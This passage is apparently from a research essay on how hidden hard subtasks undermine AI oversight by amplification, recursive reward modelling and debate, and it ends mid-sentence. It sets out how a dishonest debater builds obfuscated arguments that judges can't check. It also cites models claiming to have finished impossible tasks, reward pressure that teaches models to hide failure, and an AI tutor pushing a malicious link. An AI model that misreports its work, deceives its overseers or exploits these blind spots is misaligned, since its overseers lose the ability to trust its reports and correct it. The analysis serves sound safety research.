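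If spreading is a large part of the explanation, a list of subtasks omits some of what makes them hard. Suppose several leaves of the pull request assume that the database locks a record while a user edits it. Each may look like ten minutes' work. If the solver checking simultaneous saves discovers that the database doesn't lock records, the answers to the other leaves may be wrong, and their solvers can't know this if they see only their own pieces. Modularity would help, and so would recording which subtasks share an assumption. But the overseer first has to know about the dependency, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that people can't anticipate every dependency because some arise only while the system is being built.

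### Developers who misjudged the effect of AI

A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives overseers some reason to doubt that people know how their work went, even after they have finished it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The developers chose the tasks from their own to-do lists and split large jobs into pieces that would take an hour or two. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task.

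Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their completion times by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut them by 20%. They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had worked on these projects for years and had just finished the tasks.

One likely reason is that no developer did the same task both with and without AI. To judge the effect, developers had to compare a finished task with an imagined version of it, which is harder than remembering how long the task took. The trial therefore suggests that an overseer should be wary when a solver says that a tool, or a different way of splitting the work, made a subtask easier, but it doesn't show that people can't report their own working hours. METR (2026) gives a similar warning about its own survey of AI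 users, where it considers the most severe problem to be that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant finds it quite plausible that developers misjudged their speed on this selection of tasks with early 2025 models, but warns against generalizing further. Later evidence supports the warning. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero.

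These figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks that AI would have helped with most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. Becker and colleagues consider the data unreliable and are changing the design.

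Giving everyone the same task is one way to avoid the selection problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. The pilot didn't compare either model with working without AI, and a single task can't show how the effect varies from one subtask to another. But it measured the difference between the models directly, so nobody has to guess how the work would have gone with the other model.

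### From hours to ability

Most of these studies measure effort on work that somebody finished. Jørgensen chose typical projects whose results closely matched their specifications, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on abandoned projects. The estimate for a finished project can be badly wrong, but the customer still gets the software. An overseer also has to know whether the solver can do a subtask at all, and no one in these studies was asked to predict that.

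The methods that improved time estimates may not help much with this. A margin for surprises only covers extra hours. Recalling similar pieces of work might help if the same kind of solver did them and someone recorded the failures. Memories of what human colleagues managed could mislead an overseer about an AI model, as the token counts from Bai and colleagues already suggest for effort.

The overconfidence is more likely to carry over. Jørgensen's teams were too sure of their estimates for ordinary business software of a kind their company had built several times. People are unlikely to be better calibrated about subtasks that nobody has done before, though AI models may err in different ways.

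## How uncertain subtasks add up in a large tree

An overseer who has an honest estimate for every leaf still has to combine them into a figure for the whole tree. Adding them up can give a badly wrong answer because task times are skewed. A subtask can't take less than zero hours, but there is almost no limit on how long it can take. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) adds that delays lead to more delays, since a late project has more time in which something else can go wrong.

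### Adding up estimates

Suppose each of ten subtasks has a lognormal completion time with a median of 10 hours and σ = 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the time's logarithm. For one subtask,

most likely time = 10·e^(−1) ≈ 3.7 hours

mean time = 10·e^(1/2) ≈ 16.5 hours.

For all ten subtasks, the most likely times add up to about 37 hours, the medians to 100 and the means to about 165. Only the means add up to the expected total. If the subtasks are independent, the total exceeds 100 hours in over 80% of cases and is almost never as low as 37.

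Adding up the subtasks' upper limits overestimates the total time needed. Each of the ten subtasks has a 90% chance of finishing within 36 hours, and these limits add up to 360 hours. But about 250 hours is enough for a 90% chance of finishing all ten, because independent subtasks rarely all go badly at once.

People do make these mistakes. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, call simply adding such figures the summation fallacy. In their first two studies, professionals with estimation experience gave totals inconsistent with their own estimates for individual tasks. The third study traced the inconsistency to improper addition, which could make totals too low or too high and intervals far too wide. The fourth suggested that people make the same mistake with uncertain quantities in general.

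Software companies seem to do little about it. Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, examined estimates from 44 companies and found only two that calculated and added means. Using data from 42 software projects, he worked out that adding most likely values would lead to an average overrun of 42%, even if each of those values was accurate. For 440 smaller tasks, the figure was 16%. The two companies that added means used a standard formula:

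mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6.

The formula helps only if the minimum and maximum reflect the skew. Typical limits in the survey were 20% below and 20% above the most likely value, and with those limits the formula returns that same value.

A few uncertain leaves can dominate the total. *Time Predictions* describes a project with 443 tasks, of which 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more. The project still overran by 15% because the long overruns outweighed the savings. In an example from *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019), seven tasks have the same median, but the most uncertain one accounts for nearly half of the expected total. An overseer might learn more by asking which leaf is most uncertain than by refining the estimates for the rest.

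These results change if the subtasks depend on one another. If the ten lognormal subtasks always took exactly as long as each other, adding the most likely times or the upper limits would be correct. Adding the means is correct whether or not the subtasks are independent, but dependence can raise the means themselves. In an example from the Norwegian research institute Simula, some of the work is a fixed share of the rest, as testing might be. Simple addition gives 200 hours. Treating the parts as independent gives a mean of 251 hours, and letting the extra work grow with the main work gives 288. The same change raises the budget needed for an 85% chance of finishing from 282 hours to 345.

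### Rare impossible leaves

So far, every subtask gets finished eventually. Now suppose that an overseer splits a task in two, splits each half in two, and continues for ten levels, which gives 1,024 leaves. Each leaf has an independent 0.1% chance of being beyond the solver, however long it works. The chance that at least one is beyond it is

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%.

One more level of splitting raises this to 87%. To keep it below 5% with 1,024 leaves, the chance for each leaf can be no more than about 1 in 20,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 60,000 similar leaves without a failure, and an overseer dividing a new kind of task won't have that many.

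The assumption of independence matters a lot here. Suppose instead that the leaves form 32 groups of 32, and every leaf in a group relies on the same piece of knowledge, so the solver can do all of them or none. The chance of meeting an impossible leaf falls to about 3%, but if there is one, the solver fails on at least 32 leaves.

Dependence between leaves can also make the tree more likely to fail. Suppose the task has one hard core that splitting can't break up, and the core ends up in a random leaf. Each leaf then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing it, or about 0.1%. Each leaf is about as likely to fail as before, but the tree is certain to contain one that the solver can't do. This seems the more worrying case for oversight, because testing a random sample of leaves would probably miss the core.

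### When the average is infinite

Adding means works only if the means are finite. Take a subtask that needs at least one hour and follows a power law:

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1.

If α is above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1) hours. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, as in the fits for the school timetable and, in one analysis, for IT cost overruns. An upper limit on the time makes the mean finite, but if the limit is very high, the mean depends mostly on the limit.

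Hidden difficulty can produce such a tail even when no single leaf has one. Suppose a solver can retry a leaf and recognise success, and its chance of success per attempt, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across leaves. A leaf with p = 0.5 survives ten attempts only once in about a thousand cases. But across all leaves, the share still unsolved after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

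so 9% remain after ten attempts and 1% after 99. The mean number of attempts is infinite, because a few leaves have success rates close to zero and nobody knows which ones.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in results from small language models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over the problems improved only as a power law. They proved that this happens when enough problems have success rates near zero. They also suspect that benchmark designers help create the pattern by choosing problems with a wide range of difficulty, so an overseer's subtasks may not follow it.

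### Fixed budgets and shared pools

An overseer can give each leaf its own budget or let all the leaves draw on a shared pool. For the ten lognormal subtasks, the pool is better. Fixed budgets of 36 hours each total 360 hours and give a 35% chance that all ten finish. A pool of 250 hours gives a 90% chance, because time left over from quick leaves can go to slow ones.

Pooling works less well when the mean is infinite. Insurers pool risks because an average over many is usually steadier than a single one, and *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) confirms this for power laws with a finite mean. But in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved that when α is 1 or less, the average of several independent risks is more likely than a single one to exceed any given level above the minimum. *Diversification and Stochastic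 Dominance* (2025) reports that later work extended this result to independent risks that are not identical.

With α = 1, one leaf overruns a 10-hour budget 10% of the time. Two independent leaves that share 20 hours overrun with probability

2/20 + 2·ln(19)/20² ≈ 11.5%.

However, an overseer who needs both answers is always at least as likely to get them with a pooled budget as with separate budgets of the same total size, because whenever all the leaves fit their separate budgets, they also fit the pool. With separate budgets of 10 hours each, the chance that at least one leaf overruns is 19%. The pool loses its advantage if the leaves always take equally long, because no leaf then has hours left over when another runs out.

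The case for fixed budgets is that they limit the damage. One stuck leaf can drain a pool before other leaves have started, whereas a cap on each leaf costs the overseer only that leaf. The price of a generous cap depends on the tail:

| Tail exponent α | Average hours per leaf if 90% finish | If 99% finish | If 99.9% finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 199 | 1,999 |

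These averages include the hours spent on leaves that reach the cap. With α = 1, the overseer can cut the unfinished share tenfold for 2.3 extra hours per leaf, even though the uncapped mean is infinite. With α = 0.5, each tenfold cut multiplies the average hours per leaf by about ten. An overseer can sometimes tolerate an infinite mean, but has to set the cap in advance and accept that some leaves will go unfinished.

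### Working in parallel

If a single solver does the leaves one after another, their times add up. If each leaf has its own solver, the work ends when the slowest leaf is done. For the ten lognormal subtasks, the median finishing time in parallel is about 45 hours, compared with an expected 165 hours in sequence. For 1,024 such leaves, the median in parallel is about 246 hours, compared with an expected 16,900 in sequence. The 1,024 solvers therefore finish about 70 times faster than one would, though most of them spend most of that time waiting for the slowest leaf.

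Heavier tails make the wait longer. With the power law at α = 1, half the leaves finish within two hours, but the slowest of 1,024 has a median time of about 1,480 hours. Dependence between leaves shortens the wait if it makes them take similar times. Ten lognormal leaves that always take equally long have a median finishing time of 10 hours, compared with 45 if they are independent. But if one leaf needs another's answer, the two can't run in parallel, and their times add up.

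### Trees that are more reliable than their leaves

A large tree can be reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong will almost certainly make a mistake along the way.

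Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3, the chance of choosing the wrong move is about one in a billion, and the whole solution has about a 99.9% chance of being perfect. The system did make every move correctly. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

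In this simple model, voting helps only if p is above one half. With p = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, less often than a single vote would. The votes also have to fail independently, which was only roughly true. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding overlong and badly formatted responses reduced these shared errors.

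This experiment is strong evidence that redundancy can remove random errors from a very large tree, but it provides little evidence about hidden difficulty. Meyerson and colleagues gave every call the correct strategy and measured the error rate on a sample of moves beforehand. They acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail. Asking the same solver again doesn't help with a leaf it can't solve, so the chance of meeting such a leaf among 1,024 stays at 64%. A different solver may be able to solve it, but if one in ten of these leaves is beyond every available solver, the chance of meeting at least one that none of them can solve is still about 10%.

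The other way to make a tree reliable is to draw a conclusion that survives several failed parts. Some debate protocols require a formal version of this property, called stability. If 1,024 leaves each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing, a conclusion that can tolerate any three failures survives about 98% of the time. If the leaves instead fail in groups of 32, tolerating three failures doesn't help, because a single group failure already exceeds that limit.

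How much failed checks matter depends on the question. If three checks out of a thousand fail, an estimate of how much of a pull request has adequate tests barely changes. But a verdict that the pull request is safe to merge may depend on every check. If one of the failed checks was about simultaneous saves, the success of the others doesn't show that it is safe to merge.

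## What an unexpectedly hard subtask does to amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification trains the model on the verdict of a check, so if the check fails unnoticed, the model can repeat the mistake in its answers to later questions. In an ordinary code review, the same failure results in one bad merge.

### One round of amplification

The system that Christiano and colleagues describe runs four processes side by side. In the first, the system draws a question Q, and a human expert H puts a fixed number k of subquestions to the current model, X, before writing a final answer A. The system saves the transcript

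(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

Because human time is expensive, the second process trains another model to imitate H's choices of subquestions and final answers. In the third, this imitator takes H's place and works with X on many more questions. The system keeps only the pairs (Q, A). The fourth process, distillation, trains X on those pairs.

Suppose Q is whether a pull request is safe to merge, and k is 4. H asks X whether the change handles old data, whether it respects access rights, whether the tests cover the new code, and whether two users saving at the same moment can overwrite each other's work. X can answer all but the last.

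### A confident wrong answer

X might reply that the saves can't collide. That answer looks just like the other three, so H concludes that the pull request is safe. X then trains on the pull request paired with the verdict "safe", but on nothing about saves. In a later round, H may ask X whether that pull request is safe as one small part of judging a whole software release. If H doubts the verdict, H can't look up the check behind it, because training discards the decomposition.

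Errors can grow quickly up a tree. Suppose every question splits into two, both subanswers have to be right, and errors are independent and never cancel out. A model that gets 99% of the simplest questions right will get about 98% right one level up and 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% right six levels up. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their permutation puzzle. At each level, the expert and model together were slightly less accurate than the model alone was one level below, and the model was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating.

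However, wrong answers don't have to stay in the system. Nearly all of X's subanswers are useless when training starts, but the method still learned all five puzzles. The system trains on each pair about ten times and then removes it, so an error lasts only if newer pairs repeat it. If X soon learns to answer the question about saves, the bad verdicts will disappear. If nobody can split that question into parts that X can answer, each new batch of pairs will contain the same mistake. Lasting damage therefore comes much more from subquestions that X never learns to answer than from those it meets too early.

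Machine translation provides a rough analogy. *CycleDistill* (2025) describes a model that trains on synthetic translations over several cycles. Faulty data in one cycle could lower the model's score by 30 to 40 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the damage compounded in later cycles. Further training on accurate synthetic data largely repaired it. That repair required someone to know which data were accurate, but in the pull request example nobody knows that the answer about saves is wrong.

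The usual signs of progress might not reveal the problem either. In the 2018 puzzles, the system moved on to larger problems whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. This measures X's agreement with the combined system, so X could pass by learning wrong answers. The researchers could check whether the answers were right because they knew the true ones, but an overseer of a task beyond human scale would not know them.

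### An admission of failure, or an exhausted budget

X might instead admit that it doesn't know, as the question mark allowed in the puzzles. H can then try a different subquestion or return a question mark for the whole pull request. If H returns a question mark, X learns to answer "?" to the question about the pull request, and larger questions that depend on it will tend to get the same answer. One hard leaf can leave a large part of the tree unanswered, but it doesn't mislead anyone, and the question marks go away if X later learns to answer the leaf. Christiano and colleagues excluded question marks when they measured accuracy, since a model could otherwise have scored well by giving up on everything.

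This outcome depends on detecting the failure. In the puzzles, simple checks by a program often did so. Language models are less dependable, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites cases in which they claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks. The outcome also depends on the training method. For many real applications, Christiano and colleagues expect to learn a reward from the combined system and train X to maximise it, instead of training X to copy the answers. If that reward is higher for a plausible verdict than for a question mark, X will learn to stop admitting failure.

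The third possibility is that H runs out of subquestions. In the 2018 system, X spends about as much computation on a hard subquestion as on an easy one, so the hard one gets a worse answer but doesn't take longer. H may therefore need several subquestions to cover a hard topic. After asking about old data, H might split the question about saves into three: which database the code uses, whether it locks records, and whether any code bypasses the lock. H has then used all four subquestions and can't ask about access rights or tests. H still has to answer, and the resulting pair looks the same as it would if H had asked about everything.

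H could avoid this by asking about saves as a single subquestion and letting the system train on it separately, with its own four subquestions. But this works only if the system draws that question often enough in training. Christiano and colleagues stress that the training questions must cover all the subquestions H might ask, and they chose the distributions for the puzzles accordingly. A designer who expects simultaneous saves to be easy has little reason to include many questions about them.

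The puzzles also ruled out hard leaves. Each puzzle had primitive questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, which the system immediately answered correctly instead of leaving them to X. Every branch could therefore end in a question that was certain to be answered correctly. The puzzles show that early errors can disappear when all the leaves are answered correctly, but they don't show what happens when a leaf is answered incorrectly.

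### Good and bad trees that look the same

In debate, an obfuscated argument is one known to contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. In a comment on a write-up of her debate experiments with Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that the equivalent in amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree that uses such a decomposition may reach a wrong answer, and the overseer can't always distinguish it from a tree that reaches the right answer through a good decomposition without unpacking the entire tree.

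The comment contains a two-sentence version of the argument and a promise of a post about it. The post seems never to have appeared. A reader later couldn't find it among Barnes's posts and asked whether it was still a draft.

The argument is brief but seems right. Amplification is meant to avoid examining the whole tree, and examining part of it doesn't help much. If one of 1,024 leaves is wrong, checking 100 at random finds it about 10% of the time, and only if the checker can recognise the error. After distillation, the overseer would first have to rebuild the tree by asking the questions again.

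One advantage of amplification over debate is that no opponent chooses the subquestions to hide an error, so a bad decomposition would have to arise by accident. That may change as the models improve. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated X could eventually take over finding useful subquestions. If its training rewards answers that people find convincing, X could come to prefer decompositions whose errors people can't find.

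Rohin Shah, commenting on the same write-up, agreed that amplification would reach the wrong answer if it happened to use an obfuscated decomposition. Shah was unsure whether this would be a problem in practice, and suspected that whatever techniques researchers use to make models robust could also address it, but admitted to being very confused about how the two interact. Another commenter asked how such techniques might help.

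Some robustness techniques would probably help. If several experts split the same question in different ways and reach different answers, the overseer at least learns that one of the decompositions has failed. Training on unusual questions could also make a model more cautious about subquestions unlike any it has seen. But these techniques can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, so at best they would turn a confident wrong answer into an admission of failure.

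### When an evaluation is the hard part

In recursive reward modelling, the hard subtask is part of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. To judge the paper, the user relies on an assistant that reviews whether the experiments were sound, the writing is clear, and the results are new. Leike and colleagues point out that peer reviewers do this routinely and that it is often much easier than writing an excellent paper. That is true of the review as a whole, but one part of it may still be very hard. For example, the assistant may have to repeat an experiment to find a mistake in it.

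Leike and colleagues give one exception to their assumption that evaluating an output is easier than producing it. If the output is a bare yes or no, checking it can take as much work as answering the question. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because explanations are usually easier to check than to produce. But the explanation may still contain a step that is too hard for the assistant to check.

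They also compare the scheme to logical statements of the form

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

which means that there is some x for which φ holds whatever y is. For example, x could be a program, y an input that might crash it, and φ the statement that the program survives the input. The new agent proposes a program, the assistant proposes inputs, and the user runs the program on each one. The user's part is easy, but finding an input that crashes the program may be extremely hard. If the assistant doesn't find one, the user can't tell whether the program is sound or the assistant wasn't good enough.

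Suppose the assistant can't judge the experiments in a paper and approves them anyway. The user gives the paper a good rating, and the reward model learns to score similar papers highly. The new agent then trains to produce whatever scores well. In this respect the error does more harm than in amplification, where X only copies wrong answers. If careless experiments score as well as careful ones and take less work, the agent may move towards them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that, in AI-written research, optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the next step, this agent becomes the assistant that helps judge its successor.

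At the extreme, the evaluation stops distinguishing good work from bad. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes systems where a model judges its own work. The model and the judge can adapt to the same errors until every output counts as correct. The survey concludes that such systems need evidence independent of both.

An assistant's honest report that it can't check something is more useful in recursive reward modelling than in amplification. The user could decline to reward papers with experiments that the assistant can't judge, and the new agent would then learn to write papers that are easier to check. However, the user would also turn away good research that is hard to check. The same applies when the assistant runs out of time, as long as it reports which checks it didn't finish.

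As safeguards, Leike and colleagues propose that one agent could write the list of checks while another looks for aspects it leaves out, and that groups of agents could look for one another's mistakes. A critic might well notice that a list omits novelty, but it is less likely to object to "check that the experiments were sound", which belongs on the list whether or not the assistant can do it. Leike and colleagues add that if the errors stay bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole series of agents is aligned. But an induction needs every step to hold, so a single evaluation that is too hard would undermine the argument, even if the agents happened to behave well.

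People may not notice when an evaluation is too hard for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents writing code. The participants ran tests and inspected the outputs, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although how well they found defects varied substantially.

Other evidence supports the assumption. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments with both people and AI models in which criticising a critique was easier than criticising the original work. This is encouraging for typical cases, but for hidden difficulty the hardest evaluation in the series matters more than the typical one.

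### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried both ideas on a realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People compared alternative summaries at each level, and the model trained on their preferences. The work counts as amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and as recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are seen as help with judging the higher ones. Splitting the task also saved a lot of time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

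A leaf can be harder than it looks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks the heroine for her hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. He was asking for a dance, which is clear from the rest of the chapter but not from the passage alone. Nothing about the passage suggests that it is difficult, and the wrong summary reads well.

The training process couldn't correct such a mistake higher up. Wu and colleagues told people to judge each summary only against its direct input, which was a set of other summaries at every level above the lowest. Someone whose input mentioned a marriage proposal would have had good reason to prefer a summary that mentioned it too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that letting people consult the original text might have reduced the build-up of errors, but it would have complicated the task, and their models could read only a limited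 amount of text at once.

People rated the whole-book summaries significantly lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to accumulated errors. But over 15% of the best model's summaries scored five out of seven and over 5% scored six, so errors in the lowest-level summaries didn't make the method useless.

Poor summaries also seem to have made the training signal worse. People agreed with one another less often when they worked from less coherent summaries. This may help explain why training on every level of the tree gave disappointing results and why the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues also suspect too little tuning and poorly chosen training examples, but they didn't investigate the causes thoroughly. More training on the lowest level generally improved ratings one level up.

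Wu and colleagues did not distil the process into a model that summarises a book in one go, so the tree of summaries remained available and a reader who doubted the marriage proposal could trace it back to the original passage. Tracing doesn't help with a theme that is missing from the tree. If resentment between two characters builds through small details in many chapters, each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary. Every chapter summary can then be good even though the summary of the book misses something important.

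### Failures at individual subtasks

Recent measurements of recursive oversight mostly cover whole tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies a scheme in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then joins the overseers for the next step. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would mean odds of about ten to one, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, including one about finding backdoors in code. These figures show that such schemes can fail often, but not which subtasks fail.

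*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* comes closer, although it tests only one level of splitting and involves no training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers then read the subtasks to find out why some final answers were wrong.

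The method helped when the model flagged what it couldn't answer. On questions that required several facts from the web, it passed nearly half the subtasks to people. The final answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people working alone and 30% for the model alone.

On graduate-level science questions, only one of twelve answers was right, while the model alone got four right. On some questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and passed nothing to a person, and the final answer was still wrong. Some of the intermediate answers were mistaken, and the step that combined them could not detect the errors. A real model therefore produced the kind of confident wrong answer described in the amplification example, though twelve questions are too few to show how common this is. The participants were not experts, so passing them more subtasks might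 not have helped.

In some logic puzzles, the model's list of subtasks left out the hard part. The model translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence, but no subtask covered working out which combination of statements could be true, so that was left to the final step. Combining answers can be the hardest part of safety research too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same unproven assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would, and existing oversight schemes have no good way to account for this.

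The worst results came from questions about whether an AI system was being deceptive, where every final answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks on topics like weeds and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The model's confidence would not have helped anyone catch these errors, because when it answered deception questions without decomposing them, it was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

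*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it an open question how to split up an evaluation without losing its purpose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* suggests giving the model different instructions for deception questions and requiring every decomposition to include the step that determines the final answer. The first suggestion should help with the gardening conversation. The second works only if whoever splits the question already knows which step that is.

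## How a debater can use subclaims that nobody can solve

In amplification, a bad decomposition arises only by accident, but in debate one side may gain by building one on purpose. A debater defending a false answer can split it into subclaims that neither side can settle. The opponent then knows that one of the subclaims is false but can't say which. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, a December 2020 post. They ran into it while testing whether debate works between people.

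### The physics debates

The tests began at OpenAI in 2019, with people standing in for AI models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the purpose with the example of a physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers, and training a model on a layperson's ratings would do the same. If two arguing experts could lead a layperson to the right answer, similar rules might work for training models.

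The debaters knew much more physics than the judges. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Most questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

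Paid online workers made poor judges, partly because they didn't pay attention, so the researchers added a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition kept out people who might know the answer without the debate. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (Barnes, August 2020) also advertised for dishonest debaters who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to debate trained honest ones.

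The first debates were exchanges of free text, and they were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The researchers responded with a structured format. In each round, both debaters support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The debater who chooses the topic loses a small part of their score. A debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can win that back, but one who keeps choosing pointless questions can't.

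A dishonest debater could also exploit ambiguous wording. In the iceberg debates, one could use "the iceberg" to include the air bubble in one round and exclude it in another. The solution was cross-examination, in which a copy of the debater, saved when the debater made the statement, answers questions about what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the meaning that would help the debater's case. For human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can take the copy's place.

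Barnes and Christiano consider these problems largely solved, but the solutions help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is. Barnes and colleagues describe an early debate in which the honest side didn't know. Barnes played both debaters, who argued about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

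Barnes and Christiano later wrote out dishonest argument trees for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except to look at every node, and they believe such arguments are possible for all the physics questions they studied. Their post gives examples but no measured success rate, so it doesn't show how often such arguments would fool a judge.

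In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team hadn't robustly shown the effect in experiments. They had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them. They also hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, which fits the debate about the pipes, but that was a single debate with one person on both sides. Poor results from human debaters wouldn't show that the tactic fails for models, since Barnes suspects that models could be better at it than people.

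### A number that neither debater can factor

The clearest example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number, N, formed by multiplying two very large primes. A fast procedure such as the Miller–Rabin test can show that N is composite without finding a factor, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers.

Suppose N is the product of two primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The smaller factor is below √N, so the debater divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of N. Together, these 1,000 claims imply that N is prime. Exactly one is false, and both debaters know this because both can run the fast test.

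To win, the honest debater has to name the false claim. A debater who could always do that could also factor N, by splitting the chosen range into 1,000 smaller ones, choosing again, and repeating this until a single number was left. About a hundred choices would be enough. Since neither debater can factor N, the honest one can only guess, and the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The debate will almost certainly end in a range that contains no factor, where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

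In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues used to introduce the method, Bob could always name the false half of the range, but only because the theory assumed he had unlimited computing power.

The honest debater can object that at least one of the 1,000 claims must be false, because the fast test shows that N is composite. But the dishonest debater can reply that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake that nobody has found yet. Barnes and Christiano don't think this reply would fool a judge, because the honest debater could probably explain that finding a mistake in a fairly simple proof is much easier than factoring N. Failing to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is correct, while failing to find a factor is little evidence that N is prime.

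### Hiding one false leaf among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give an example in formal logic that doesn't depend on factoring. The dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F and picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true. The debater then makes two claims:

A

A ⇒ F

The second claim means "if A is true, then F is true", which is false only if A is true and F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

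The debater can split any claim X again by picking another uncertain statement, B, and claiming

B ⇒ X

(B ⇒ X) ⇒ X.

If X is true, both of these are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. Splitting both original claims this way gives four claims, one of which is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one.

Every further level doubles the number of leaves and halves the chance that a given leaf is false. At depth 10 there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, so checking 20 at random finds the error with probability

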